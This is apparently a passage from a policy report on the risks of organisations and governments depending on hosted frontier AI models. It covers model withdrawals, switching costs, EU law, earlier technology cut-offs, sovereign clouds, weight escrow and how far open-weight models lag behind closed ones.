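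An anonymous official who pays for Claude at home estimated getting as much done there in 20 minutes as in four hours on government systems. The Pentagon's platform, GenAI.mil, didn't let staff build agents or connect a model to their email, and the official didn't blame the government's choice of model for the difference. If the estimate is anywhere near right, the tools and connections around a model can matter much more than which model it is. An operator that switches to an equally good model but loses its connections to other software should expect work to slow down.

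None of this evidence comes from a controlled comparison, in which the Pentagon would have given Claude and its successor the same tasks and recorded the time and errors. The Pentagon has published no such comparison and no total cost. The grid company could run this kind of test cheaply on its own past alarms.

### Days without cover

A simple calculation shows how notice, preparation and a fallback work together. Suppose that a developer withdraws a model for S days after giving N days' notice. The operator needs R days to replace it and starts when the notice arrives. Its fallback, such as extra staff sorting alarms by hand, can carry the work for F days. The number of days without cover is then:

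max(0, min(S, R − N) − F)

R − N is the replacement work still left when the model disappears. The gap closes when the old model returns or the new one is ready, whichever comes first, so the formula takes the smaller number. It then subtracts the days the fallback covers.

The suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026 lasted 18 days and came without notice, so S is 18 and N is 0. The other two values, 120 days for R and 5 for F, are invented.

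| Withdrawal | Notice | Days without cover |
|---|---|---|
| 18 days | None | 13 |
| Permanent | None | 115 |
| Permanent | 60 days, Anthropic's minimum before retiring a model | 55 |
| Permanent | Six months | 0 |

The right preparation depends on the length of the withdrawal. If the grid company halved its replacement time to 60 days, it would have a new model 60 days sooner after a permanent withdrawal without notice. It would gain nothing in an 18-day suspension, because the old model would still come back first. A longer fallback helps in both cases. If staff could have sorted alarms by hand for 18 days, the June suspension would have left no gap.

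The Pentagon's own dates give a less artificial R of 214 days, the time from Hegseth's announcement to 29 September. If Anthropic had been able to remove its copies on the first day, and the Pentagon had still needed 214 days and had the same five-day fallback, the gap would have been 209 days. The Pentagon would surely have worked faster in that case, so 209 days is closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

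The formula doesn't account for the fact that operators don't know S when a suspension begins. On 12 June no customer knew that Fable 5 would return in 18 days. An operator that began a 120-day replacement would have wasted part of the work, while one that waited would have lost the days it spent waiting if the suspension had become permanent. The formula also assumes that the fallback does the whole job, but people sorting alarms would probably be too tired to do that by their second week.

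### When the second supplier fails too

Michael said the Pentagon's reliance on one model would have been a mistake even without its quarrel with the supplier, because the supplier could have fallen behind its competitors. The Pentagon now uses several models. But a second supplier protects an operator only if it keeps working when the first one stops, and two suppliers can have more dependencies in common than their customer realises.

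If the grid company rents its main and backup models through one cloud account, a billing dispute or an outage cuts off both. Pendleton and colleagues, who warned about the concentration of cloud services in 2024, write that several large outages have since shown the risk to be real. The two suppliers may even use the same model. As Breaking Defense notes, users may not realize that an application relies on Anthropic, so a backup product from another company could turn out to run on Claude.

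The developers of a model and its replacement may also be subject to the same government. The Pentagon has no great problem with OpenAI, Google and xAI all being American. But a foreign state that depends on one American model and keeps another in reserve is protected only against a developer's business decisions, not against an order from the US government. In late June, while Fable 5 was still suspended, OpenAI was restricting its own newest models, so a customer might not have been allowed to buy the best substitute.

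The integrator's work can also fail with both models. If the alarm assistant's instructions were written for the first model and nobody has tried them on the second, the contract provides a backup, but there is no evidence that it works. Capacity could also run short. If one developer cut off thousands of customers, they would turn to its rivals on the same day, and the rivals might limit each customer's use.

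An operator that uses two suppliers pays for both whether or not their models fail independently, but it gets much less protection if the failures have a shared cause. Suppose, for illustration, that each model is unavailable 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, both models are down together 0.01% of the time, which is less than an hour a year. If half of each model's failures have a shared cause, both are down about 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year.

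Pentagon analysts reach the new models through Maven, as they did with Claude. Palantir operates Maven, so their access still depends on Palantir.

### What European law requires

Two EU laws make it easier to leave a technology supplier, but they deal mostly with data and contracts. The Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives customers of cloud services the right to switch providers. A hosted model probably counts as such a service, though the lawmakers had ordinary cloud computing in mind. The provider can demand at most two months' notice. It normally has 30 days after that to complete the switch, or up to seven months if it can justify why 30 days isn't technically feasible. The customer can extend this period once, and the provider must keep the service running until the switch is complete. From 12 January 2027, providers may not charge for switching.

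Under the Act, the grid company could take its questions, its instructions and the model's answers with it. It could not take the model, because the Act excludes material protected as the provider's intellectual property or trade secrets. This exclusion would probably cover the weights of a version that the developer had trained further on the company's data.

The Act's rules on "functional equivalence" come closest to regulating behaviour. The term roughly means that the new service produces a comparable result from the same input. But only providers of basic computing infrastructure, such as servers and storage, have to help customers achieve this. A developer that sells access to a model would more likely have a lighter duty to offer open interfaces and export the data in a usable format, and the Act doesn't require anyone to make the second model sort alarms like the first.

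The other law is the Digital Operational Resilience Act, or DORA, which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms in the EU since January 2025. If an outside technology service supports a critical or important function, the firm needs an exit plan that identifies alternatives and sets out how the firm will move its data and the service. The firm must test the plan sufficiently and review it periodically. The contract must provide for an adequate transition period in which the supplier keeps providing the service. Before signing, the firm must also consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace, and whether the firm already depends too heavily on that supplier or on others closely connected to that supplier.

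DORA covers model behaviour indirectly. A firm must be able to leave a provider without harming the continuity or quality of its service to clients, and a bank could hardly show that for a fraud-detection model without trying a second model on real cases. The law doesn't specify how similar the two models' results should be, so a bank could satisfy a lenient supervisor with a well-written document and a brief exercise. DORA doesn't cover power or water companies.

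Neither law would have kept Fable 5 running in June. The Data Act's switching rights start only when a customer decides to leave, and the American order would have overridden a transition period in a contract. A tested exit plan would still have helped, because the bank can carry out most of it without the supplier.

### Are models becoming interchangeable?

There is a good case that switching models will soon stop being a serious problem. Several developers sell models of roughly similar ability, the best one changes every few months, and software with a vendor-neutral interface can send the same question to any of these models. The Pentagon replaced the only frontier model on its classified systems during a war, and if Michael is right, many users preferred the replacement.

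That argument is fairly convincing for everyday work such as summarising a report, and probably for sorting alarms too. But similar ability removes only one part of the work of switching, which is finding a good enough substitute. OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon almost at once, and nearly all of the seven months came after that.

Claude's role in the Pentagon was also relatively easy to replace. Kahn described it as more like a chatbot on top of existing software than an agent, with no connection to anything that could fire a weapon. An agent that opens repair orders or changes settings would need new permissions and much more testing. Pendleton and colleagues warn that changing course will become too costly. That is a forecast, and better testing tools could lower the cost, but the Pentagon's experience with a model that only gave advice makes it easier to believe.

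An operator can make its model easier to replace. If the grid company keeps its instructions separate from the software, stores a set of past incidents with known causes and tests a second model on them every few months, R might fall from 120 days to a few days. The second model could be an open-weight one. The company would pay for this every year and might never use it, so an operator under pressure to cut costs will be tempted to assume that the models are already interchangeable.

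The assumption is weakest in cyber defence. In May, while his department was removing Claude, Michael described Mythos, an Anthropic model that finds software flaws, as a separate national security matter. One of the BBC's sources said Pentagon employees kept using Mythos throughout the dispute.

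## Why does dependence come to light suddenly?

Dependence on a supplier is hard to see while the supplier keeps delivering. Public Sénat's *Anthropic : la « guerre de l’IA » est-elle déclarée ?* reports that the French senator Catherine Morin-Desailly said the American order of June 2026, which took away two frontier models, had abruptly exposed things that some people already knew. She had been warning about Europe's dependence for years, but hardly anyone had to act on it until June.

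Operators and governments could find much of this dependence sooner by listing what they rely on and practising how to work without it. Past cut-offs of other technology suggest that they rarely do this thoroughly, and no infrastructure operator appears to have published the results of running for a day without its frontier model.

### While everyone wants the same thing

The grid company wants its alarms sorted, the developer wants to be paid, and both governments are content with the trade. While they all agree, the alarm assistant runs the same way whether the company has a strong right to it or none, so only a disagreement would show whose decision prevails.

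The Business and Trade Committee's *UK trade deal with the US, India and EU* (2026) records a parliamentary hearing in February 2026 at which the MP Charlie Maynard said Microsoft was "completely embedded" in British government and asked whether he should be concerned. Hugh Milward, who runs the company's corporate affairs in Britain, gave the usual reasons not to worry. He said that its data centres were "not on wheels", that Britain was probably its second most important market, and that the US government had an interest in exporting American technology. These are good reasons to expect that the US government will rarely interfere, but they don't show what would happen to the service if it did.

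Britain's AI Security Institute tests new models before release under voluntary agreements with the developers. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving the institute access, the first time it had left the institute out. Later that month, the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep their next models from the institute until American authorities had tested them, according to a Politico report relayed by ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. In October, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute would get early access again after talks with Washington. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reported the announcement and quoted his warning that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

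The developers may have misjudged their own position too. FrenchWeb's *Le jour où la Silicon Valley a compris qu’elle n’était pas souveraine* argues that the main discovery in June was that American laboratories depend on Washington. Investors had valued them as global businesses, assuming that models would move freely across borders. That had been true for so long that people had almost stopped noticing the assumption.

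### Inside other products, and missing from the contract

A model can also be several companies away from the operator that depends on it. Suppose the grid company buys software that turns customers' phone calls into outage reports. The software firm sends each recording to a transcription service, which uses a frontier model to summarize it. The grid company's list of suppliers includes only the software firm. Its network monitors detect only traffic to the software firm, because the transcription service's server sends the request to the model's developer. To find the model, the grid company would have to ask the software firm, which might have to ask the transcription service.

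Larger firms often can't answer such questions even about the tools they bought themselves. TechRadar's *Why governance and visibility are the real defense against AI sovereignty risks*, an opinion piece by the head of a security software company, says that many businesses will give an estimate when asked for a full inventory of their AI, because departments adopt models separately. His company sells products to such businesses, but the Australian operators had a similar experience when they found that vendors had switched on AI features in approved software.

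Contracts also make dependence hard to see. An operator that checks its supply agreement will find a clause for most problems it can remember, but it will notice a missing clause only if it imagines an event that nobody has experienced. By 15 June, three days after the two models became unavailable, the law firm Bristows was advising on the contractual consequences, though the security concern behind the order was still unclear (Bristows' *Anthropic suspends access to Fable and Mythos models* (2026)). It was then too late to negotiate better terms for that suspension.

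### Skills that nobody has used lately

An operator may treat its staff as a fallback because they did the work before it adopted the model. The evidence on whether staff can still do that work comes from other professions and is mixed.

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put sixteen airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and took away some of the automation. The pilots were a little rusty at scanning instruments and handling the aircraft, but mostly coped. They had more trouble keeping track of where they were, working out the next navigation step and recognising that an instrument had failed. Sorting alarms is closer to these mental tasks than to handling the controls, so it is probably a skill that fades.

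Medicine has a more direct measurement. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres started using AI to spot growths in the bowel. Doctors found at least one growth of the relevant kind in 28.4% of these examinations before the tool was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between patients or a heavier workload may explain part of the fall, and the tool was a narrow image program, not a frontier model. But if the effect is real, it appeared within months, and the centres' ordinary results would not have shown it while the AI was on.

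### Small decisions and an uncounted total

Each operator can make a sensible decision about its own risk and still add to a national one. Suppose fifty water companies use the same model to plan repairs, and each intends to bring in ten engineers from outside agencies if the model becomes unavailable. The plan works for any one company, but if all fifty lose the model on the same night, they will ask for five hundred engineers, and the agencies have only sixty. The shortage can be seen in advance only by adding the plans together, and nobody at a water company has that job.

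At the February hearing, the MP Dan Aldridge described the wider pattern in his committee's phrase, "private sector ownership of public risk". A government may lack the figures it needs to add up, and it can also count the wrong thing. According to an analysis relayed by the University of Oxford, Britain hosts about 4% of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control over only about 0.1%. Counting data centres on British soil would give the first number, but the second better indicates what Britain could keep running in a dispute.

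### Four earlier cut-offs

SpaceX switched on Starlink, its satellite internet service, in Ukraine within days of Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, after a Ukrainian minister asked Elon Musk for it on Twitter. Ukraine's army came to use it for command, artillery and drones, and treated it as dependable support from a friendly company. In September 2022 Ukraine asked for coverage near Crimea so that sea drones could attack the Russian fleet, and Musk refused.

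Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk first claimed that he had ordered working coverage to be switched off around Crimea. Isaacson corrected this after Musk said the coverage had never been on. In July 2025, a Reuters investigation described a different episode from the same month as the Crimea one, in which Musk allegedly ordered a shutdown over parts of southern Ukraine during a counteroffensive. SpaceX called that report inaccurate. It is therefore well established that coverage for Crimea was refused, but not that Musk ordered a shutdown. SpaceX made the Crimea decision itself, which agrees with Chavez's account of the company's limits. In June 2023 the Pentagon announced that it had contracted with SpaceX for service in Ukraine, so some of the terms now depended on a paid agreement rather than Musk's goodwill. Ukraine kept using Starlink because nothing else could provide the service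 on that scale.

The International Criminal Court in The Hague used Microsoft for email and office work. In February 2025 the United States sanctioned its chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, over the court's arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had blocked Khan's email account and that he had moved to the Swiss provider Proton. The agency described the court as "virtually paralyzed", according to heise online's *Criminal Court*. Email alone can't have caused this, because Khan's British bank accounts were also blocked and other service providers had cut back their work for the court.

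Who disconnected the account is still disputed. heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court* reports that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company had never ended or suspended its services to the court. That could be literally true even if one man had lost his account. When a member of the British Parliament asked what the case meant for the government's own use of Microsoft, the government replied in July 2025 that Microsoft had "strongly denied" the action and that it would be inappropriate to say much more (Parallel Parliament's *Microsoft* (2025)). The government was relying on Microsoft's word about its own conduct.

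Milward later told MPs that the court, not Microsoft, had made the decision. According to Chavez, Microsoft corrected this testimony after reports indicated that it had warned the court to cut Khan off or lose the service entirely. The company apologised to the committee but still maintains that the court decides which of its users have access (Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*). Most likely, the court cut Khan off itself, under pressure from Washington that Microsoft passed on. In October 2025 the court decided to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source alternative. Benjamin Thorne, a specialist in international criminal law, warned that "a critical vulnerability may remain" in the court's system for managing evidence (University of Reading's *ICC's Microsoft break is significant break from US tech* (2025)).

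Nayara Energy runs one of India's largest oil refineries, and the Russian company Rosneft owns about 49% of it. Nayara had paid for its Microsoft licences and had little reason to think that European law could affect their use in Gujarat. The EU sanctioned Nayara on 18 July 2025, and four days later Microsoft suspended its services, cutting staff off from Outlook email and Teams. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, arguing that neither American nor Indian law required the suspension and that Microsoft had acted on its own reading of the EU's rules. Microsoft had restored the service by 30 July, before the court ruled, but Nayara had already moved its email to an Indian provider. EU sanctions prompted the suspension, but Microsoft chose to apply them in India and then to restore the service. That autumn Indian ministers were promoting the Indian office software Zoho, though a tariff dispute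 with Washington was probably at least as important a reason as the Nayara suspension.

The CrowdStrike failure was an accident. CrowdStrike makes security software that runs deep inside Windows, and many cautious customers had set it to stay one or two versions behind the latest. On 19 July 2024 the company sent out a small file of detection rules that made computers crash because it expected 21 inputs and the program supplied 20. The customers' settings delayed new versions of the program but not these files, so their computers crashed too. A grid company would have a similar false sense of safety if it pinned the version of a model while the developer remained free to change the filters around it.

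CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers had crashed, less than 1% of those running Windows. That small share understated the disruption, because the computers included machines at airlines, hospitals and emergency call centres. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and recovered much later than its competitors, partly because its crew-tracking system could not catch up. When Delta sought damages, CrowdStrike said the contract capped its liability at a few million dollars. CrowdStrike now releases such files in stages and lets customers delay them.

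| Case | Who caused it | What might have exposed the risk earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Starlink near Crimea, 2022 | SpaceX, by its own decision | Asking SpaceX to agree in writing where and for what the army could use the service |
| Court email, 2025 | The US government, through sanctions that Microsoft passed on | Asking what would happen to the whole court if Washington sanctioned one official |
| Nayara, 2025 | Microsoft, in response to EU sanctions | Asking which countries' sanctions Microsoft would apply in India |
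| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Nobody intended it | Asking which files the delay setting covered, then testing it |

The questions in the last column are easy to write in hindsight. A lawyer at the court could well have thought of the sanctions question, because the United States had already sanctioned the court's previous prosecutor in 2020. Nayara's question was harder to foresee. Even when asked, a supplier may not know its own answer until a government pressures it.

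### What governments found out after June

Politicians quickly admitted the problem. Denmark's digitalisation minister, Christina Egelund, said her country had "rather naively bought into platforms that we do not control ourselves", according to Dagens. The technical director of BullWall, a security company that supplies Danish public authorities, said the shutdown had changed his view of how dependable foreign AI services were. At the G7 summit in Évian, President Macron urged the United States not to keep the best AI to itself. He warned that American AI firms could lose value if they switched off access like a light switch (Newsday, 2026). This was partly a bargaining argument, since he appealed to the firms' interests and didn't claim that France could do without them.

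Britain went further and ordered a review. In August the Financial Times reported that the Cabinet Office had told the business department to urgently assess what would happen if the country lost access to frontier models. Lumenova AI's *A Preview of Everyone’s Problem* (2026), a software vendor's summary of that report, describes a review in two parts. The economic part covers what British firms would lose if they went even a few weeks without a new model that competitors abroad were using. The security part covers whether foreign users of the newest models could exploit weaknesses in British systems before anyone had repaired them. Officials were particularly worried about a restriction that lasted longer than June's.

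The work was due within weeks, but the government does not appear to have published any findings. As reported, both parts of its terms mainly concern getting a new model late. Neither clearly covers which hospitals, banks or power companies would have to stop some operations if a model they already use disappeared. A review could assess late access using economic estimates made in London, but it would need information from operators to find out what would stop.

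In a 7 July report, the House of Commons science committee wrote that Britain "may not be able to count on its allies" for important technology (eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence*). The government had defined sovereignty partly as leverage, meaning that Britain could rely on other countries for some technology if they also needed something from Britain. The committee doubted that this would be enough, according to Computer Weekly's *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition*. Britain's failed attempt to get an exemption in June supports the committee's view, at least for requests made over a weekend.

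CNA's *UK risks becoming 'AI customer' rather than creator, advisers warn* reports that in October the government's own science advisers warned that Britain could become a "high-value AI customer" with little say over the technology, and asked for one official to lead on the subject. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed the lack of statutory powers for access to models among the gaps in British law. Most of this evidence is judgement about where the country stands, and little of it measures what would fail.

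### Looking for the gap beforehand

A national risk register lists bad things that could happen to a country, such as a pandemic or a long power cut. A summary by the University of Surrey proposes adding the loss of frontier AI to these registers and to procurement terms. That might make a ministry responsible for the risk. But to know whom to call, officials would still need a separate dependency register that lists which services use which models and through whom.

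Banking has the most advanced example. Under DORA, each financial firm in the EU must keep a register of its technology contracts, including important subcontractors, and give it to its supervisor. In a 2024 rehearsal with over a thousand firms, only 6.5% of the registers passed all 116 data checks, though about half of the others failed fewer than five. In November 2025, supervisors used the first real registers to name 19 suppliers as critical to European finance, including Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud businesses.

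None of the 19 was a company that mainly develops frontier models. This may mean that banks didn't depend much on such companies in 2025. But a bank that uses Claude through Amazon's cloud contracts with Amazon, so a careless entry could record the cloud company and miss the model. For AI, the register would need to name the model as well as the seller. A TechRadar article suggests recording where each tool's model sits, what data it can reach, who can use it, and how a change in vendor policy or export controls would affect the work. An infrastructure regulator would also want to know how many hours the work can wait and when someone last tried doing it without the model.

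A complete register of which services rely on which AI models carries risks. An attacker who stole it would know which single supplier to disrupt, and a foreign government could learn from it where pressure would hurt most. The register would also go out of date whenever a vendor changed the model behind its product. So a regulator might do better with a short, well-protected list of essential services than with a long one covering every chatbot.

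Drills can reveal dependencies that a supplier list misses. The grid company could block the alarm assistant for one shift and replay a past storm in its training simulator, where no customers are at risk. It would then compare how long staff took to find each fault, and how many they got wrong, with the results from a shift that had the assistant. It should also watch for other tools that stop working. If the maintenance planner fails at the same moment, the company has found a second use of the model that its supplier list omitted. To find such uses, the model has to be blocked in the vendors' test systems too, because a block on the company's own network won't affect calls that start on a vendor's server.

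Other industries already practise for failures. Netflix has long used a program that shuts down its servers at random during working hours, so that engineers are there to find the weak points. Mistakes can do more harm at a hospital than at a video service, but a hospital can run the same test on a copy of its systems.

The best evidence on manual operation comes from an attack in December 2015, when hackers took over the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut off about 225,000 customers. The companies sent crews to substations to operate the breakers by hand and restored power within about six hours. They could do this because the equipment still had manual controls and the staff knew how to use them. This doesn't show that a more automated company could manage as well, or that staff could diagnose faults without software.

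ITPro's *A big tech taskforce has unveiled a blueprint for UK AI leadership* reports that Project SAIL, a British industry taskforce, wants the government to require fallbacks for public services that rely on hosted frontier models, starting with health care. Its backers include executives at Microsoft and Cisco, which might sell some of what hospitals would need to comply. The idea is still sound, as long as hospitals have to demonstrate their fallbacks rather than just describe them. Staff have to keep treating patients, so they will find time for a drill only if someone pays for it.

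### Is a rare risk getting too much attention?

These cases are a biased sample. People remember the court's email because it was shocking, and nobody writes about the organisations whose Microsoft accounts worked normally that week. Chavez himself calls such cut-offs rare. People also interpreted the June suspension according to what they already believed. Journal du Net's *L'Europe s'inquiète après la désactivation de Mythos 5 et Fable 5* collected the reactions of French party leaders, who each treated the suspension as proof of the need for a policy such as more support for the French developer Mistral, public purchasing of European products, the use of national savings for digital infrastructure, or simpler rules.

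One event is too little evidence for a reliable estimate of the annual risk that a government will order a model off the market. Developers have sold frontier models to businesses for a little under four years, counting from GPT-4 in March 2023, and in that time one government has forced a model on general sale off the market worldwide. If such orders arrive independently and at a steady rate, a standard 95% interval for that rate runs from about one every 150 years to about three every two years. The steady rate is also doubtful, because governments have become much more interested in these models since 2023.

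Counting completed cut-offs can also make the danger look smaller than it is, because a threat may be enough. In February 2026 the US Treasury proposed barring the Swiss bank MBaer from the American financial system. The next day the bank dropped its appeal against a Swiss order revoking its licence and went into liquidation, and the Treasury never finalised the measure. MBaer was already in trouble at home, so the American threat was not the only cause. A count of completed American cut-offs would still leave out this case, along with any customer that quietly did what its supplier asked after a private warning, as the court may have done.

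Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, found the June order somewhat encouraging because it cut off Americans' access to the model too. He also warned that Washington could use access to AI as leverage (Fakti.bg's *UK Urgently Assesses Economic Impact of Potential Loss of Access*). The order looks less encouraging now, because Washington then let approved American organisations regain access to Mythos 5 before anyone else.

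Operators don't need to know how often governments will act to justify a tested fallback, because they will certainly lose access to models for more ordinary reasons. A developer retires each model after a year or two, and services fail for an hour now and then. The same fallback helps in all these cases, so the grid company can justify a drill even if it thinks another June is very unlikely. The frequency of government orders matters much more for expensive protection that has little other use, such as paying for a national model mainly in case Washington withdraws an American one.

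## Can local hosting, open-weight models or national models restore control?

If an operator has a copy of a model's weights on machines that its own staff run, it regains most of the control it lacks over a hosted model. It can keep using the model even if the developer objects, and it can stay on the version it tested. But it can't improve the model much, so it slowly falls behind anyone who still receives new versions. Sovereign clouds from American companies protect an operator less than their name suggests, and almost no state can train a frontier model domestically.

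### What American companies sell as a sovereign cloud

The sovereign clouds that Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell range from ordinary services with extra controls to a Google cloud with no outside connection. Chavez reports that Amazon plans to let only EU citizens operate its sovereign cloud, and that Google also sells regional clouds run by local companies. Microsoft has pledged to challenge any order to suspend its European operations, and its partners could use a copy of its code kept in Switzerland if needed.

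If the US Treasury put the hypothetical grid company on a sanctions list, an American firm that kept serving it would break American law, whatever the terms of their contract. Microsoft could go to court, as it has pledged, but it would probably have to obey while the case was pending. Export controls override contracts in the same way, and they can apply to a whole country or type of user as well as to a named company.

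Chavez concludes that none of these products can prevent a cut-off, but they can slow it down, make it harder to hide and give a local partner grounds to contest it. Like advance notice, a delay gives the operator time to switch to another model. If local staff can keep a service going for three weeks after the order to cut it off, that may be enough for an operator that has already tested a second model.

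The Swiss copy could in principle last longer. But a European partner would need enough engineers who understood the code, machines to run it on and the willingness to use it. Washington could threaten the partner's access to American technology, as it could threaten Telekom Deutschland over its Iranian customer. The partner would also have to fix security flaws without Microsoft's help. And it might have no frontier model to offer, because the copy may not include any model weights.

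Sovereign clouds do somewhat better at keeping data from the American government. If the customer holds the encryption keys, an order to Microsoft produces only encrypted files. But a model has to process a question to answer it, and encryption alone doesn't protect the text during processing. Chavez says confidential computing, which shields data inside the chip while a program works on it, is closing this gap for inference but isn't yet a complete solution.

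### Europe's four assurance levels

The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), proposed on 3 June, is based on the view that these tailored products "do not address the core sovereignty issues". It would sort cloud services for the public sector into four levels. The table summarizes the criteria in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026).

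| Level | What the provider must show | Foreign control of the provider |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A base in the EU, with machines and customer data there. The provider assesses itself | Allowed, unless the home country makes it report software flaws to the authorities before anyone is known to have exploited them |
| 2 | Staff in the EU as well, an independent audit, and blocks on remote tampering through foreign software | Allowed if the provider can prevent foreign disruption and need not apply foreign sanctions that EU or national law doesn't recognise |
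| 3 | Staff who are EU citizens | Barred, unless the Commission has approved the home country |
| 4 | No foreign control over how the software develops, and a higher security certificate | Barred |

Public bodies would need at least level 1 for all their cloud services. Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services* reports that each member state would decide which services need more. The Commission expects that most public services won't need the highest levels. That is probably right for a library catalogue, but level 1 has no rule about foreign orders to stop a service, so a level 1 service could still have lost access to Fable 5 in June 2026.

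Level 2 will be the hardest to apply to American companies. It requires the provider to prevent the "possibility of disruption" by a foreign state. No American-owned company could meet that requirement if it were read literally, because the US government can give orders to the parent company. A more lenient reading might let a company pass if it had local managers, local staff and a spare copy of its code, but a hospital's officially certified service could then still stop. Chavez thinks the act threatens to shut American providers out of the middle levels. The Commission could still let some of them into level 3 by approving the United States, if it found that American safeguards removed the risk of disruption and unauthorised access to data.

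The proposal isn't law yet. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, decide on it as equals, according to the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI Development Act* file. Inside Global Tech's legal analysis, *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026), predicts that the levels will be one of the main disputes between the two institutions, so the criteria could change a good deal.

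Even unchanged, the buying rules would mostly not cover the grid company if it is private, because they bind public bodies. However, the Commission could later require private companies in highly critical sectors to assess and reduce their risks. It also expects regulated companies to make the same demands as public buyers.

### Would a European owner be enough?

Chavez's main objection is that a service that depends on American inputs can be cut off, whoever owns the provider. A European company may run its cloud on American chips, software and models, and rely on American updates and support. He fears that Europe will spend years and billions of euros on an uncertain return while falling behind technologically.

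The Commission bases its case on market concentration. European providers' share of their own cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has stayed there, while three foreign companies hold more than 70%. One foreign decision could therefore disrupt a large part of the continent's public services. The Commission also thinks public purchasing can rebuild a European industry that no single hospital or ministry could support. It doesn't claim to remove every dependence, and its criteria don't cover hardware.

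Chavez is right about the inputs, but they don't all fail at the same speed. When a developer stops serving a hosted model, the alarm assistant stops working immediately. When a software company stops sending updates, the cloud keeps running but becomes less secure over the following months. Chips already installed normally keep working for years after an export ban. A European owner with European staff can therefore make some sudden losses gradual, which leaves time to find replacements. Chavez seems to undervalue this benefit.

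The proposal does least to protect against the fastest way to lose an AI system, which is for the developer to withdraw access to its model. It counts online access to an AI system as a cloud service but excludes "the AI system itself and its underlying model". Its rules on keeping data in the EU would push providers to run models there, since customers' questions are also data. But the rules don't require a developer to give a European provider model weights that the provider may keep using after a dispute. A public hospital could therefore buy the best-certified cloud service in Europe and still have no control over the model it runs there.

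### Closed models on the customer's own machines

Some developers sell closed models that can run outside the developers' own data centres. Google has offered its Gemini models on the disconnected version of its cloud since 2025. Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada license models to companies that want to run them privately. Anthropic supplied the Pentagon in a similar way through the department's contractors, but a national security customer in the developer's own country has far more influence over the developer than a foreign electricity company does.

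The buyer usually gets a licence for a fixed period, with limits on copying the model or using its answers to train a competing model. Once the licence ends, the operator normally has to stop using the model, even if it would still run. A state that wants continuity should therefore ask for the right to keep using the last version after the supplier withdraws, and to move it to new hardware when the old machines fail.

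Developers may encrypt the weights so that only an approved chip can read them. This protects the weights against theft, but the chip needs a key to decrypt them. If the machine has to fetch that key from the developer's server every time it restarts, a local copy will keep working after a cut-off only until the next restart, such as after a power failure. An operator can test for this by disconnecting the machine from the internet, restarting it and checking whether the model still runs.

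A truly separate copy of the model gives the operator most of the five abilities, but the operator still depends on the developer for repairs and so should have a second model ready.

Frontier developers have good reasons to limit sales of models that run on a customer's own machines. A rival or hostile state that stole a copy would gain the results of years of work, and the developer couldn't withdraw a copy that turned out to be dangerous. A small country may therefore be able to buy an older model to run itself but only rent the newest one.

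### Leaving the weights with a third party

Software buyers have long protected themselves through escrow. The supplier leaves its source code with a neutral agent, who releases it to the customer if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops maintaining the product. Microsoft's Swiss copy applies a similar idea to a whole cloud. Escrow companies now advertise the service for AI models, but a small specialised model is much easier to deposit than a frontier one.

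The release condition needs the most care in an escrow contract for frontier weights. An escrow contract may give the supplier weeks to dispute a release, and control-room operators can't wait that long. The parties would need a condition that the escrow agent can check at once, such as 72 hours without service.

American law could also apply to weights held abroad. As Woodward and Rogoyski note, the order of June 2026 covered re-exports and transfers within a country as well as exports. An agent in Zurich who released an American model to a hospital in Denmark during such an order could be breaking the rule that binds the developer. The files would be in Switzerland, so the agent could physically release them, but an agent with American clients would hesitate. A state could reduce this problem by storing an encrypted copy in advance, with a local court or regulator holding the key. It would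 then need no help from abroad to open the file, but the developer would have to trust that government not to open it early.

A deposited model is useful only if somebody can run it. The agent would need the weights, the software that serves the model, and suitable machines on call. It would also have to update the deposit with each new release and occasionally start the model from the stored files to confirm that they work. This is feasible for one or two models on which a country's hospitals rely. A developer might agree more readily if the deposit were always one version behind, because an older model is less valuable to a thief.

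### How far behind are open-weight models?

A state that uses open-weight models needs no such negotiation. How useful these models are depends on how far they lag behind closed ones and on what the operator needs them for.

The British and American governments' test of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July 2026 is a good guide to the lag in cyber work, where it matters most. Besides the simulated attack on a company network, the testers used ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can build working attacks from recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web code in browsers such as Chrome. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for the previous best open-weight model. It did not achieve the most serious result, running its own code on the target, in any of the 41 tasks, while the most capable closed models did so in about 20. The exact scores are uncertain because this is one benchmark with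 few tasks, but the gap between Kimi K3 and the closed models on the most serious result is large.

The network test allows a rough estimate of the lag in months. In July, Kimi K3 got a little over halfway on average, about as far as Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had reported for the best public models in March. If the two simulations were similarly difficult, the open model matched the best public models of about four to six months earlier. The lag may be longer or shorter on other tasks. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that it has fluctuated and may not stay small.

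A half-year lag behind frontier models hardly matters for an alarm assistant. Woodward and Rogoyski think much defensive cyber work doesn't need frontier models either, including sorting through logs, reviewing code and deciding which flaws to patch first.

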